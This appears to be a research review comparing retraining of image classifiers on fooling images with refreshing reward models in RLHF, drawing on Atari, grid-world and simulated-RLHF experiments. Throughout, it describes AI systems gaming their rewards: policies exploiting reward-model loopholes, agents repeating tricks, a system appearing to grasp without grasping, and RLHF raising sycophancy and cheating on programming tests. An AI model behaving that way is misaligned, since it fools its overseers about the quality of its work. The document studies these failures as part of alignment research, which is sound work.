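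These results mean that researchers can't count fooling images by confidence alone. On AlexNet, nearly every picture that a search brought to 99% confidence was unrecognisable, so confidence was a reasonable measure of fooling. On an adversarially trained network, the search may produce a recognisable picture of a dog, which the network is right to label a dog with 99% confidence. People also have to judge the pictures, as Zhou and Firestone's volunteers did for the original fooling images, but none of the groups in this section reports such a test.

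The link between this training and recognisable features may hold only for images. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), other kinds of data don't show the same match between robust features and patterns people perceive, and adversarial training can make a model's behaviour harder to explain.

### Training around both real and unrelated pictures

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, found that adversarially trained networks often became confident during a search before any feature of the class was visible, even if recognisable features appeared by the end. They combined the two methods, training for the correct label around real photographs and for equal confidence in every class around a large collection of unrelated pictures.

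They tested the networks on unrelated pictures from other collections and on noise, first unaltered and then after a fresh attack. The attack was stronger than the search used in training, with 100 steps and five restarts. The last two columns give the chance that a random CIFAR-10 photograph gets higher confidence than a random unrelated picture, so 50% means confidence can't separate the two.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Unrelated pictures, unaltered | Unrelated pictures, after attack |
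|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Low confidence on unrelated pictures, no search | 96.4% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| Low confidence around unrelated pictures, with search | 94.1% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| Adversarial training on photographs | 90.8% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| Both kinds of search | 93.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

Training without a search again did well on unaltered pictures and failed under attack. The combined method did best under attack and lost less accuracy than adversarial training alone. It was much weaker on CIFAR-100, where it scored only 54.5%.

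The attack could change a picture by a straight-line distance of at most 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that is less than five levels out of 255 per colour value. A search for fooling images can make much larger changes. When Augustin and colleagues allowed up to three times that distance, confidence usually rose only as features of the class appeared, but in some cases it reached 100% with no interpretable features. The combined network therefore still has fooling images.

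They also tested JEM, a classifier that also learns how likely an image is. Even without an attack, JEM gave a real photograph higher confidence than an image of uniform noise only 11.8% of the time, although its designers had reported that it doesn't confidently classify nonsensical images.

The search used in training has to be strong enough. When training used unrelated photographs instead of noise, a 20-step search often failed to find the nearby image that the network was most confident about, and the network gradually became easier to fool. Increasing the search to 40 steps didn't fully solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, the researchers had to use a smaller network for the version without adversarial training, and on CIFAR-100 they couldn't get that version to work. Adding adversarial training on photographs made training stable.

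### Recognisable pictures from an unchanged model

A search can also produce recognisable pictures from a model that has had no such training. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, left CLIP unchanged and altered how the search represents a picture. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, it adjusts a stack of layers P_r, from a single coloured square up to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and adds them together:

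picture = ½ + ½ · tanh( sum over r of P_r, enlarged to full size )

The tanh function keeps every value within the valid range. At each of 100 steps, the search improves all the layers at once, using 32 randomly shifted copies of the picture with added noise. The results include recognisable volcanoes, city streets and national flags. Searching over the pixels directly produced noise-like patterns. Shifted copies and a combination of three CLIP models added some structure, but coherent pictures appeared only with the layers.

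The experiment didn't make CLIP harder to fool. CLIP still matches the noise-like patterns to their captions, and a defender can't force an attacker to use the layered search. But the experiment shows that recognisable images are weak evidence about a model unless the search could also have produced unrecognisable ones. Santurkar and colleagues' evidence is stronger in this respect because they adjusted the pixels directly.

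Fort and Whitaker conclude that ordinary classifiers and image-text models contain much of the knowledge needed to generate pictures. This complicates the explanation that classifiers have fooling images because they never learn what real images look like. CLIP seems to have learned a good deal about what real images look like, but an image can still score highly without looking real. The method was unreliable with some CLIP models, and they have no full theory of why it works.

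### Comparison with the reject-class loop

| Method | New searches during training | Where the search can go | Training target | Test after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject class on digits | After each complete retraining, 14 times | Any CPPN picture | Reject class | Same search, usually succeeds |
| Introspective networks | Every round, 70 for textures | From noise or the last round's images | "False", or a lower score for the imitated class | Similar search, accepted pictures resemble the data |
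| Confidence-enhancing training | Every training step | Near noise images | Equal confidence | Longer search in the same region fails, rescaled noise sometimes succeeds |
| Adversarial training (Santurkar and colleagues) | Every training step | Near real photographs | Correct label | Much wider search, recognisable pictures |
| Combined method (Augustin and colleagues) | Every training step | Near photographs and unrelated pictures | Correct label or equal confidence | Stronger search at the same distance, mostly fails on CIFAR-10 |
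| Layered search (Fort and Whitaker) | None | All resolutions at once | None | Direct pixel search still gives noise-like patterns |

The successful methods used far more searches than the reject-class experiment. Confidence-enhancing training searches the neighborhoods of roughly six million noise images over 100 passes through MNIST's training images, while that experiment's last digit network had trained on 19,000 fooling images. Searching often isn't enough by itself. The CLIP retraining by Freiberger and colleagues also searched after every batch, but it followed one slowly changing image, whereas confidence-enhancing training starts from new noise each time.

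The training target probably matters less than the number and variety of searches for fooling images, although no experiment here changed only the target. Training a classifier to give every class equal confidence on generated images has a known weakness far from the training images, which Vernekar and colleagues saw in their two-cluster example. A reject class trained with a new search at every step might avoid this weakness.

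Confidence fell most clearly for attacks confined to a small region around known images. None of these groups reports evolving CPPN pictures against its finished classifier, so their results can't be compared directly with the fifteen rounds of retraining on digits.

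## How refreshing a reward model resembles retraining on fooling images

Refreshing a reward model follows the same cycle of searching, labelling and retraining, where training the policy serves as the search, so it could fail the way the reject class did on digits. But people label the new examples and a penalty limits the search, so the outcome could differ.

### The refresh procedure

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the procedure out as an algorithm. It starts from a language model that developers have already trained on examples of good answers. One round goes like this:

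1. Give the current policy a set of prompts and sample two outputs for each.
2. Ask people which output in each pair is better.
3. Add these comparisons to those from earlier rounds and train a reward model on them.
4. Train the policy to get high scores from the new reward model, beginning either from the original language model or from the latest policy.
5. Return to step 1 with the newly trained policy.

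Most of the steps have variants. In step 3, developers can use only the newest comparisons, or keep the reward models from all rounds and average their scores. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a version for agents in which the method selects the pairs people see. It trains several reward models on the same comparisons, samples up to 200 records of the current policy's behaviour and forms every possible pair. Since 200 records make 19,900 pairs, far more than people would want to label, it requests labels only for the pairs on which the models disagree most.

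### The two formulas

The reward model usually learns from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of paired contests into scores:

P(y₀ preferred to y₁ | x) = 1 / [1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀))]

Here x is the prompt, y₀ and y₁ are the two outputs, and R(x, y) is the reward model's score for output y. Equal scores give each output a 50% probability of being chosen, and a two-point lead for y₀ raises its probability to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If people chose the output that scored two points lower, the model had given that choice a probability of only 12%, so training narrows or reverses the gap.

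This is the softmax function with two classes, so anything that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out. A comparison therefore gives no information about a feature that both outputs have to the same degree.

In step 4, the policy's training maximises the average of a second quantity:

R(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces y in response to x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) is positive when the policy produces y more often than the starting model does. Its average over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence, and β sets how heavily that divergence counts against the reward.

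Suppose the starting model would write a certain piece of nonsense once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. For a policy that always writes it, the logarithm is about 115. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 11.5 points, so the policy gains from writing the nonsense only if the reward model scores it more than 11.5 points above ordinary replies. If β is 0.0001, the usual value in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the penalty is about 0.01 points and hardly restrains the policy.

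### The two loops side by side

The left column describes the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

| | Retraining on fooling images | Refreshing a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What the search looks for | A picture that gets high confidence for one class | A policy whose outputs score highly on many prompts |
| Who searches | Researchers, with an evolutionary program, to find faults | Developers, through the policy's ordinary training, to improve it |
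| Label for new examples | Reject class, assigned automatically | People's choice between two outputs |
| Start of the next search | New random pictures | The starting model or the latest policy |
| Limits on the search | Drawing method, number of generations | KL penalty, number of training steps |
| Success | A fresh search finds no unrecognisable picture with high confidence | People judge the new policy's outputs to be better as their scores rise |

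A fooling image has to work only once, but a policy gains most from a trick that raises its score on many prompts, so it tends to repeat the same tricks. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one policy to reply as a counsellor and another to write stories. By the end of training, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly all the stories, whatever the prompt, contained the word "galactic".

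Every refresh includes a new attack, because the next policy trains against the new reward model. The reward model's score rises both when the outputs improve and when the policy finds a new way to fool the reward model, so someone has to judge the outputs separately to tell whether the attack succeeded.

### Who has made the comparison

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) described a learning system and its reward function as adversaries. The system can try anything that raises its reward, while the reward function stays fixed. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for situations the system rates highly but a person would rate low. They likened this to generative adversarial networks, and said the checking agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the system it checks. They also proposed adversarial training for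 learned reward functions, but expected it to address only some kinds of reward hacking.

Two years later, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, named adversarial inputs as one possible source of loopholes in a reward model. They thought a better reward model could close such loopholes in principle, but said that whether this works in practice was possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. They also noted that the estimated reward can go to infinity for extreme inputs, because of the same straight-line growth that underlies Hein and colleagues' theorem. A classifier can at least have a reject class whose score grows faster than the others, but a standard reward model has only one output.

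In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave of FAR AI, a nonprofit research group, calls the reward model a helper that developers use to train the main system. Because the helper's score is the training signal, training partly rewards the main system for finding the helper's errors. In a table labeled as subjective, Gleave rates the risk of exploitation as high for RLHF and low to medium for imitation of human examples. New human feedback can correct a reward model during training, but only if it arrives in time and the exploit doesn't fool people as well.

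*Reward Under Attack* (2026) treats attacks on inputs and policy training as points on one scale. It tests process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, first with simple text edits, then with gradient-based search and finally with reinforcement learning. Policies trained on these rewards scored close to the maximum, but the accuracy of their answers stagnated.

Wolf and colleagues ask most directly whether repeatedly refreshing the reward model resolves overoptimisation, postpones it, or leads to a recurring cycle in which the policy exploits the reward model in new ways. In their simulations, overoptimisation shrank over the rounds but did not disappear.

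### Why refreshing might work better

A reject label carries little information because it groups all fooling images together, even if some are closer to a real digit than others. A network can also learn to recognise how the images are drawn instead of what is wrong with them, as the photograph classifier seems to have done. In a refresh, both outputs in a pair usually come from the same policy, so their shared style cancels out in the comparison. People can also rank two bad outputs, such as a slightly padded answer above a heavily padded one, which gives the next policy a direction to improve in.

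The same cancellation can hide a fault that most outputs share. If 60% of replies begin with "Okay", 48% of random pairs contain one reply that does and one that doesn't, so people's choices can show whether the opening makes replies better. But if 99% of outputs share a fault, only 2% of pairs differ in it, and the comparisons contain little evidence against it. Including outputs from another policy would bring back pairs that differ. The version in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* includes them, although its stated reason is to make the comparison with another method fairer.

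The KL penalty is the clearest advantage. A strong penalty keeps the policy near text that the starting model might have written, which is the kind of text the first comparisons cover. The image defences that worked best against an attack also faced searches that had to stay near known pictures. But Gleave points out that reward models for language still gave high scores to gibberish in projects that had retrained them repeatedly, so those projects still needed the penalty.

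Leike and colleagues mention another limit on the search, which is that an agent can only produce inputs to the reward model through its actions. This restricts an agent in a video game, which can't draw arbitrary pixels on the screen. It restricts a language model much less, because whatever text it writes goes to the reward model.

Finally, a reward model may need to be right only about the outputs the policy currently produces. Readers debated this in the comments on the forum copy of Gleave's article. One commenter argued that RLHF doesn't need a reward model that withstands every attack, because each batch of feedback makes the reward model good enough for a little more training, and the next batch corrects it again. On this view, a fragile reward model only means that people have to label more outputs, and the commenter expected the cost of this to keep falling as models improved.

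A defender of the article partly agreed, saying that the reward model would probably become accurate with enough rounds, but that the number of labels could grow exponentially if people had to correct most exploits one by one. The defender also asked why RLHF should do better than explicit adversarial training, which still leaves models open to attack. The first commenter replied that nobody needs a reward model that is right about every input.

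The disagreement is about how far each correction generalises and how far the policy moves before the next one. The digit experiment is weak evidence about refreshing because nothing kept its new searches near the old fooling images, and a policy that moves only a short way between refreshes is easier to defend against.

### Why refreshing might work worse

Fooling images get their reject labels automatically, whereas refreshing a reward model requires people to read and compare outputs. Leike and colleagues warn that even if adversarial training fixes the reward model, it may require more labels than people can practically provide. Gleave worries that a policy can exploit an error faster than people can supply corrections.

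People also make mistakes, and training can select for outputs that cause them. A fooling image by definition doesn't fool people, so the reject label is nearly always right. But a reward model trained on human choices may give high scores to whatever impresses people, including a confident tone or an answer that only looks complete. Gleave cites a system that learned to appear to grasp an object without doing so. If the people comparing two outputs prefer the misleading one, refreshing the reward model on their choices reinforces the error. The model then predicts their choices better without measuring quality any better, and further rounds with the same labellers won't help.

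Policies can also carry faults from one round to the next. An image search starts over each time, but a developer who continues with the latest policy keeps everything it has learned, including tricks that worked on the old reward model. In Wolf and colleagues' set-up, the KL penalty then measures distance from the policy at the start of the round, so small shifts can add up over several rounds. Restarting from the original model avoids this but loses the progress from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting was more reliable and that overoptimised policies were hard to repair.

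Gleave suggests a compromise in which developers correct the reward model, reset the policy to an earlier checkpoint, and retrain it from there. The reward model can then reward an exploit the first time, as long as it doesn't keep rewarding the same one. The defender in the forum discussion expected this to need more labels than ordinary RLHF. The advantage would be that the final policy had never been rewarded for the exploit. The defender feared that without the reset, later corrections might teach the policy to hide a fault instead of removing it.

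### Reward models retrained with automatic labels

A few experiments have resembled the image loop more closely by deliberately searching for faults or labelling them without people, but their results differ.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking policy to write replies that the target reward model scored above the average for the starting model's replies but a second reward model scored low. Over 80% of its attacks on three leading reward models succeeded, some with replies that lacked punctuation or had random text in the middle. To defend against these attacks, they paired each attacking reply with an ordinary one labelled as better, added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and policies could train for three times as many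 steps without signs of reward hacking.

That is much better than the result on digits, but the attack depends on disagreement between two reward models. It can't find errors that both models share, and they may well share some if they learned from similar comparisons. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, give this as the reason the method did less well in their tests. They trained a policy to exploit a reward model while evading a detector, and in one comparison simply retrained the reward model on what that policy found. With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary RLHF raised the rate of sycophancy, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the retrained reward model, it rose to 43.1%. Ordinary RLHF raised the rate of cheating on programming tests from 3.8% to 56.9%,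 compared with 32.3% after retraining. One round therefore removed about three-quarters of the increase in sycophancy but less than half of the increase in cheating.

The closest match to the fifteen rounds on digits is a single retraining by Baldo and colleagues. Their counselling reward model had learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on psychologists' annotations. While a policy trained against it, a language model listed 20 undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favour, such as asking several questions at once. The researchers then built about 15,000 new pairs, in which they ranked a high-scoring reply with none of these habits above a reply with at least one. They retrained the reward model on these pairs and trained a new policy against it. As before, the policy's score on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell while its score from the reward model kept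 rising. The habits listed this time were mostly different.

This looks like the recurring outcome, but it is one run with one reward model. The lists might have differed somewhat even without retraining, and training a second policy against the unchanged reward model would have shown by how much. The labels were also weaker than in a real refresh. The better reply in each pair had to score in the old reward model's top quarter, so the new pairs could repeat some of that model's errors. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, at 78.48% and 78.61%, so this standard test did not show how reliable either would be when a policy was trained against it.

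### What the comparison predicts

If the comparison holds, a refreshed reward model should judge the previous policy's outputs much more accurately than those of a new policy trained against it. Testing this requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model, such as a gold reward or careful human judgement.

Such a measure could also distinguish Wolf and colleagues' three outcomes. In each round, researchers would train the policy well past the usual stopping point and record the KL divergence at which true quality peaks. If refreshing resolves the problem, quality will eventually level off instead of falling, however long training continues. If refreshing only postpones the problem, the peak will come at a higher KL divergence each round, but quality will still fall afterward. If the problem recurs, the peak will stay at about the same KL divergence while the policy exploits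 different flaws in the reward model.

Weakening the KL penalty after the last refresh should bring faults back, because the comparisons cover only the kinds of outputs that earlier policies produced. The image experiments also suggest that spreading labels over frequent refreshes on varied outputs will work better than collecting the same number in a few large batches. A trait that nearly every output shares should persist when both outputs in each pair come from the latest policy, and fade faster when some outputs come from another policy.

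When labellers have little time or expertise, their errors should let approval keep rising from round to round, even where experts who check the same outputs with more time find that quality has stopped improving. This prediction has no counterpart in the image experiments.

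## Experiments in games: updated reward models against frozen ones

Testing a refreshed reward model requires a separate measure of quality, and in games the score provides one. Researchers can hide the score from the agent, train it on comparisons alone, and check afterwards how many points it earned. They can also use the score to simulate the labeller, with a short program that picks whichever of two clips earned more points. The program costs almost nothing to run, and its choices always match the score.

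### Comparisons throughout training or only at the start

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks, such as running and balancing a pole. On the games, they blacked out the score and withheld the signals that a life or a game had ended. The labeller, a person or the program, chose between two clips, each one to two seconds long. The reward model scores each moment, and the sum of these scores over a clip replaces R in the Bradley-Terry formula. New comparisons arrived throughout training, so the reward model always learned from fairly recent play.

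On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agents close to agents trained on the true reward. In the games, which were harder, agents trained with simulated labels matched or nearly matched agents trained on the true score in BeamRider and Pong. They approached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Q*bert, and never reached it in Space Invaders or Breakout. In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than the true score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car.

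In another version, Christiano and colleagues used about the same number of simulated comparisons as before, but collected them all at the beginning, when the agent had learned nothing, and never updated the reward model again. They report that agents trained this way did poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up long rallies that repeated the same movements.

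Their explanation is that an agent gets into different situations as it improves, so early comparisons capture only part of the true reward. Pong fits this explanation, because a beginner misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so early clips probably show many lost points and very few won ones. Later comparisons would have added examples of winning points. The experiment doesn't show whether a reward model updated until the end of training still needs updates after that.

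### A finished reward model and a new agent

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested this on nine games. Six came from the earlier experiment. In the other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent rarely does well by exploring at random, so agents first imitated recordings of a human player. Training then ran for 500 rounds. In each round, the agent played 100,000 steps with a fixed reward model, the labeller compared some of the new clips, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, including 500 before the first round, so each round added about 13. The digit experiment had far fewer rounds and added 1,000 images in most of them.

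For each game, Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with an updated reward model, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents trained with updates had averaged about 35,000, 3,000 and 52,000 points. The paper gives no figures for the drop, but its charts clearly show the reward model's score rising dramatically while the game score collapsed.

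They trace the loopholes to rewards with imprecise timing. Suppose picking up a key earns a point, but the reward model gives the point three steps early, as the agent approaches. A comparison depends only on the total reward over a 25-step clip. Of the 28 possible clips that include the approach or the pickup, 22 include both and have the correct total, so most comparisons can't reveal the error. An agent could then collect the reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away, without ever picking it up.

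An ordinary check, comparing the learned reward with the true score on the trained agent's own play, would have missed this. Ibarz and colleagues found that the two matched reasonably well in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge with simulated labels. That check resembles testing a retrained classifier on old fooling images.

Updating the reward model exposed and corrected loopholes. Some agents trained with updates also went through periods when the reward model's score rose and the game score fell, especially when labels contained errors, but these periods passed. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. They explain that once an agent uses an exploit often, it appears in the clips and the labeller can mark it down. They compare this to adversarial training. Their result supports the forum commenter who argued that a fragile reward model is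 good enough if the next batch of labels corrects it in time.

However, most of these experiments used simulated labels that agreed with the score. Agents trained on human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Random mistakes in 5% to 10% of labels explain part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge. The person comparing clips of that game also penalised deaths, which don't lower the score, and the agent became passive. More updates to the reward model would not have fixed this as long as the labeller kept the same preference.

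### Relearning

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* to the frozen test, which they call relearning. A first agent, the sampler, trains together with the reward model and supplies the clips for comparison. The researchers then freeze the reward model, train a new agent on it from random starting weights, and measure the new agent's true reward. All the labels were simulated.

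| Environment | What they varied | First agent | New agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | First agent's total training, from 1 to 8 million steps | Better with more training | Worse with more training |
| Grid of 20 by 20 cells, two rooms | One reward network or the average of five | About the same with either | One network: inconsistent, some with almost no reward. Five: all at least as good as the first agent |
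| Grid of 10 by 10 cells, one goal | First agent's total training | Improves, then levels off | Improve, then level off slightly higher |

The experiments compare true rewards but set no threshold for failure, so there is no overall failure rate. In the two-room grid with a single network, some new agents did much better than the first agent, and almost as many did much worse.

For HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues trained ten reward models at each setting and five new agents on each model, or 50 agents per setting. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, so the amount of labelling can't explain the trend. When the first agent trained longer between batches of comparisons, nearly all its clips showed good running. The researchers suggest that the reward model then had too few examples of the stages between falling over and running well to guide a new agent through them.

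If so, this isn't quite the same failure as fooling. A fooled reward model gives a high score to bad behaviour, whereas a new agent without guidance may get low scores from both the reward model and the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues plotted both measures and showed that their agents had found loopholes. The HalfCheetah results include only the true reward, which isn't enough to distinguish the two failures.

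The two-room grid is a clearer case of fooling. The agent earns reward by staying in the inside room, so the first agent seldom left it, and the comparisons contained little about the outside. A single network sometimes gave an outside cell a higher reward than any inside cell. McKinney and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly instead of training the new agent by trial and error, so their search was more thorough than any of the attacks on image classifiers.

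Averaging five networks helped because they made different errors outside. If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging reduces their typical size by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, which makes a false peak less likely to exceed the real reward inside. The first agent did about as well with one network as with five, so the difference didn't show in its performance.

McKinney and colleagues warn that their environments and true rewards are very simple, and that the failures in Atari may have other causes. The effect also isn't universal. In the small grid, the learned reward moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps, by a standard measure of distance, but new agents did no worse.

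### Accurate where the current agent goes

Efficient training tends to make a reward model accurate mainly about the current agent's behaviour. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that comparisons chosen to improve the reward model overall often did little for the agent, while comparisons of behaviour close to the current policy helped it learn with less feedback. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, to give new ones enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, the model was no longer training on any clips of the agent's early play, although a new agent would start by playing like a beginner. Forgetting those clips can't be the whole explanation, because Ibarz and colleagues kept every comparison and still found loopholes in three games.

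Relearning corresponds closely to a fresh attack on a retrained classifier. The new agent can take a route that the first agent never took. Fresh attacks fooled nearly all of the retrained digit classifiers, whereas new agents clearly exploited the reward model in three of nine Atari games. One reason may be that, as Leike and colleagues pointed out, an agent in a game can't draw arbitrary pixels. Each Atari result also comes from a single frozen reward model, so the share of games with clear exploitation might change with another set of models.

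The environment can change as well as the agent. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a grid world in which a learned reward trained agents about as well as the true one. But the reward model gave full reward whenever the goal block was missing from the picture, because it had not learned to recognise an agent reaching the goal. In a new grid with an object that destroys the goal, it would reward the agent for going to that object.

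A version of the loop used in robotics is even closer to the reject class. Engineers sometimes train a classifier on pictures of a finished task and use the logarithm of its confidence as the reward. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), a robot's policy can learn to reach unfamiliar states that the classifier mistakes for success, and preventing this would require failure examples that cover the whole space of states. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, includes a remedy called VICE, which adds every state the policy visits to the failure examples and updates the classifier after each round.

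VICE needs no labeller, but it labels successful attempts as failures. Once the policy does the task well, its states look like the examples of success and the classifier can't tell them apart, as with introspective networks. *SERL* compares this setup to a generative adversarial network, with the policy as the generator. The discriminator that Lee and colleagues tested accepted pictures that didn't look like faces, so VICE's final classifier might also be a poor reward for training a new robot, though *SERL* reports no such test.

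### Reward models that can train a new agent

Some finished reward models do work with new agents. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for faults in a reward model before any agent trains on it. The program uses a learned model of the environment to invent four kinds of behaviour: behaviour the reward model scores very high, behaviour it scores very low, behaviour that several copies of it score differently, and behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. A simulated user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward model trains on the labels, and the search starts again. The search for high scores is much like a search for fooling images, except that the user decides whether the result is really bad.

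In a navigation task, the training agent started far from a trap and the test agent started near it. The finished reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the new agent never entered the trap. Reward models trained on clips from the ordinary starting point did not learn to recognise the trap, and their agents crashed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues set up the task to favour their method, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other tasks. But their method also did better in a car-racing game where training and testing started the same way, because it produced more varied examples.

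*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* contains the most direct follow-up experiment to McKinney and colleagues. Its method starts with a flawed reward function written by a person and learns a correction from simulated comparisons. The researchers then trained new agents on the corrected rewards in simulations of motorway traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin treatment. The agents reached nearly the best possible performance in all three. With much longer training, the traffic and pandemic agents stayed as good or improved, but the insulin agents eventually got worse. The researchers advise training new agents for no longer than the agents used during the repair were trained.

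The good results are likely due partly to the procedure already including relearning. In these three simulations, every round reset the agent to the same starting policy before training it on the latest reward, so a new search tested each correction. The insulin result suggests that the protection extends only about as far as those searches did. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that a longer search fooled classifiers that would have looked safer under a shorter one.

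In one experiment from the same paper, repeated updates to an ordinary reward model didn't fix the problem. An agent in a small grid world earns a point the first time it visits each tomato plant. In the early clips, agents that spent more time among the tomatoes always watered more plants. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model gave points for every step spent at a plant, and the agent stayed at a single one. True performance fell after some batches of comparisons and recovered after others. This is closer to a recurring fault than anything Ibarz and colleagues saw with updated reward models, though the experiment used simulated labels and a very simple world.

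*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) helps to show when freezing a reward model is safe. Its agents trained on finished reward models did as well as agents trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. They learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and couldn't look for new situations, so they had little chance to find loopholes.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), agents could explore freely. A frozen reward model was enough in environments where the early data already reflected the true reward, but elsewhere the agent exploited the model and the agent's performance collapsed. Updating the reward model would not have helped, because the new training data came from a faulty reward signal instead of a labeller, and the model would have learned to reward the exploit.

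## Simulated RLHF: repeated refreshes measured against a known reward

A language model's replies have no built-in score, and paying people to judge them through several rounds of training is expensive, so researchers often use a large reward model instead. It labels the comparisons, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the large model then scores the trained policy. Researchers call this score the gold reward and treat it as the true quality within the experiment.

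### A large reward model as the labeller

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this method. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models, called proxies, had between 3 million and 3 billion. In each of 100,000 pairs of replies, the gold model picked the one it scored higher. The researchers then searched for high proxy scores using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

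One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten replies, a small proxy picked "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). From a hundred, it picked a reply about tornadoes (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). The larger sample gave the proxy more chances to overrate a bad reply. Results from single prompts are noisy, though, and on this one the gold score recovered when the sample grew to thousands.

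The gold model is right by definition, so the method can't detect mistakes that human labellers would make. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxies share errors, the proxies will look more reliable than they would with human labels.

### How the gold reward rises and falls

With reinforcement learning, the average gold reward closely followed this curve:

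R(d) = d · (α − β · log d), where d = √KL

Here log is the natural logarithm, and KL is the KL divergence from the starting policy to the trained one, so d measures how far training has moved the policy. The starting policy's reward is set to zero. α describes how much reward the policy gains as it moves away from its start, and β describes how quickly those gains shrink with distance. Both can depend on the reward model's size and on how many comparisons it learned from.

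Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

| KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.39 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 625 | 25 | −1.09 |

The gold reward peaks at a KL of about 55 and is back near zero at 400. In general, it peaks where log d equals α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log d equals α/β, so the second KL is always about 7.4 times the first. The proxy's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice that the gold reward has peaked.

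Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the proxy's score. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, only half of any gain in the score is real, but the gold reward still goes up. The second appears when the policy's outputs no longer resemble the comparisons the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think this second error is mostly responsible for β and the eventual fall in gold reward. It also more closely resembles the error behind fooling images, which score highly because they are unlike anything in the training data.

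Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more training. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

Policies trained with a KL penalty had no higher gold reward at any given KL than policies trained without one. The penalty limited how far the policy moved, much as stopping training early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty helps a refresh only by limiting the search, and developers could get the same benefit by refreshing sooner.

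### What the curve predicts for repeated refreshes

Gao and colleagues didn't refresh their reward models, but they worked out what their curve would imply if someone did. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each one contributes (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)), and together they give

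R(d) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

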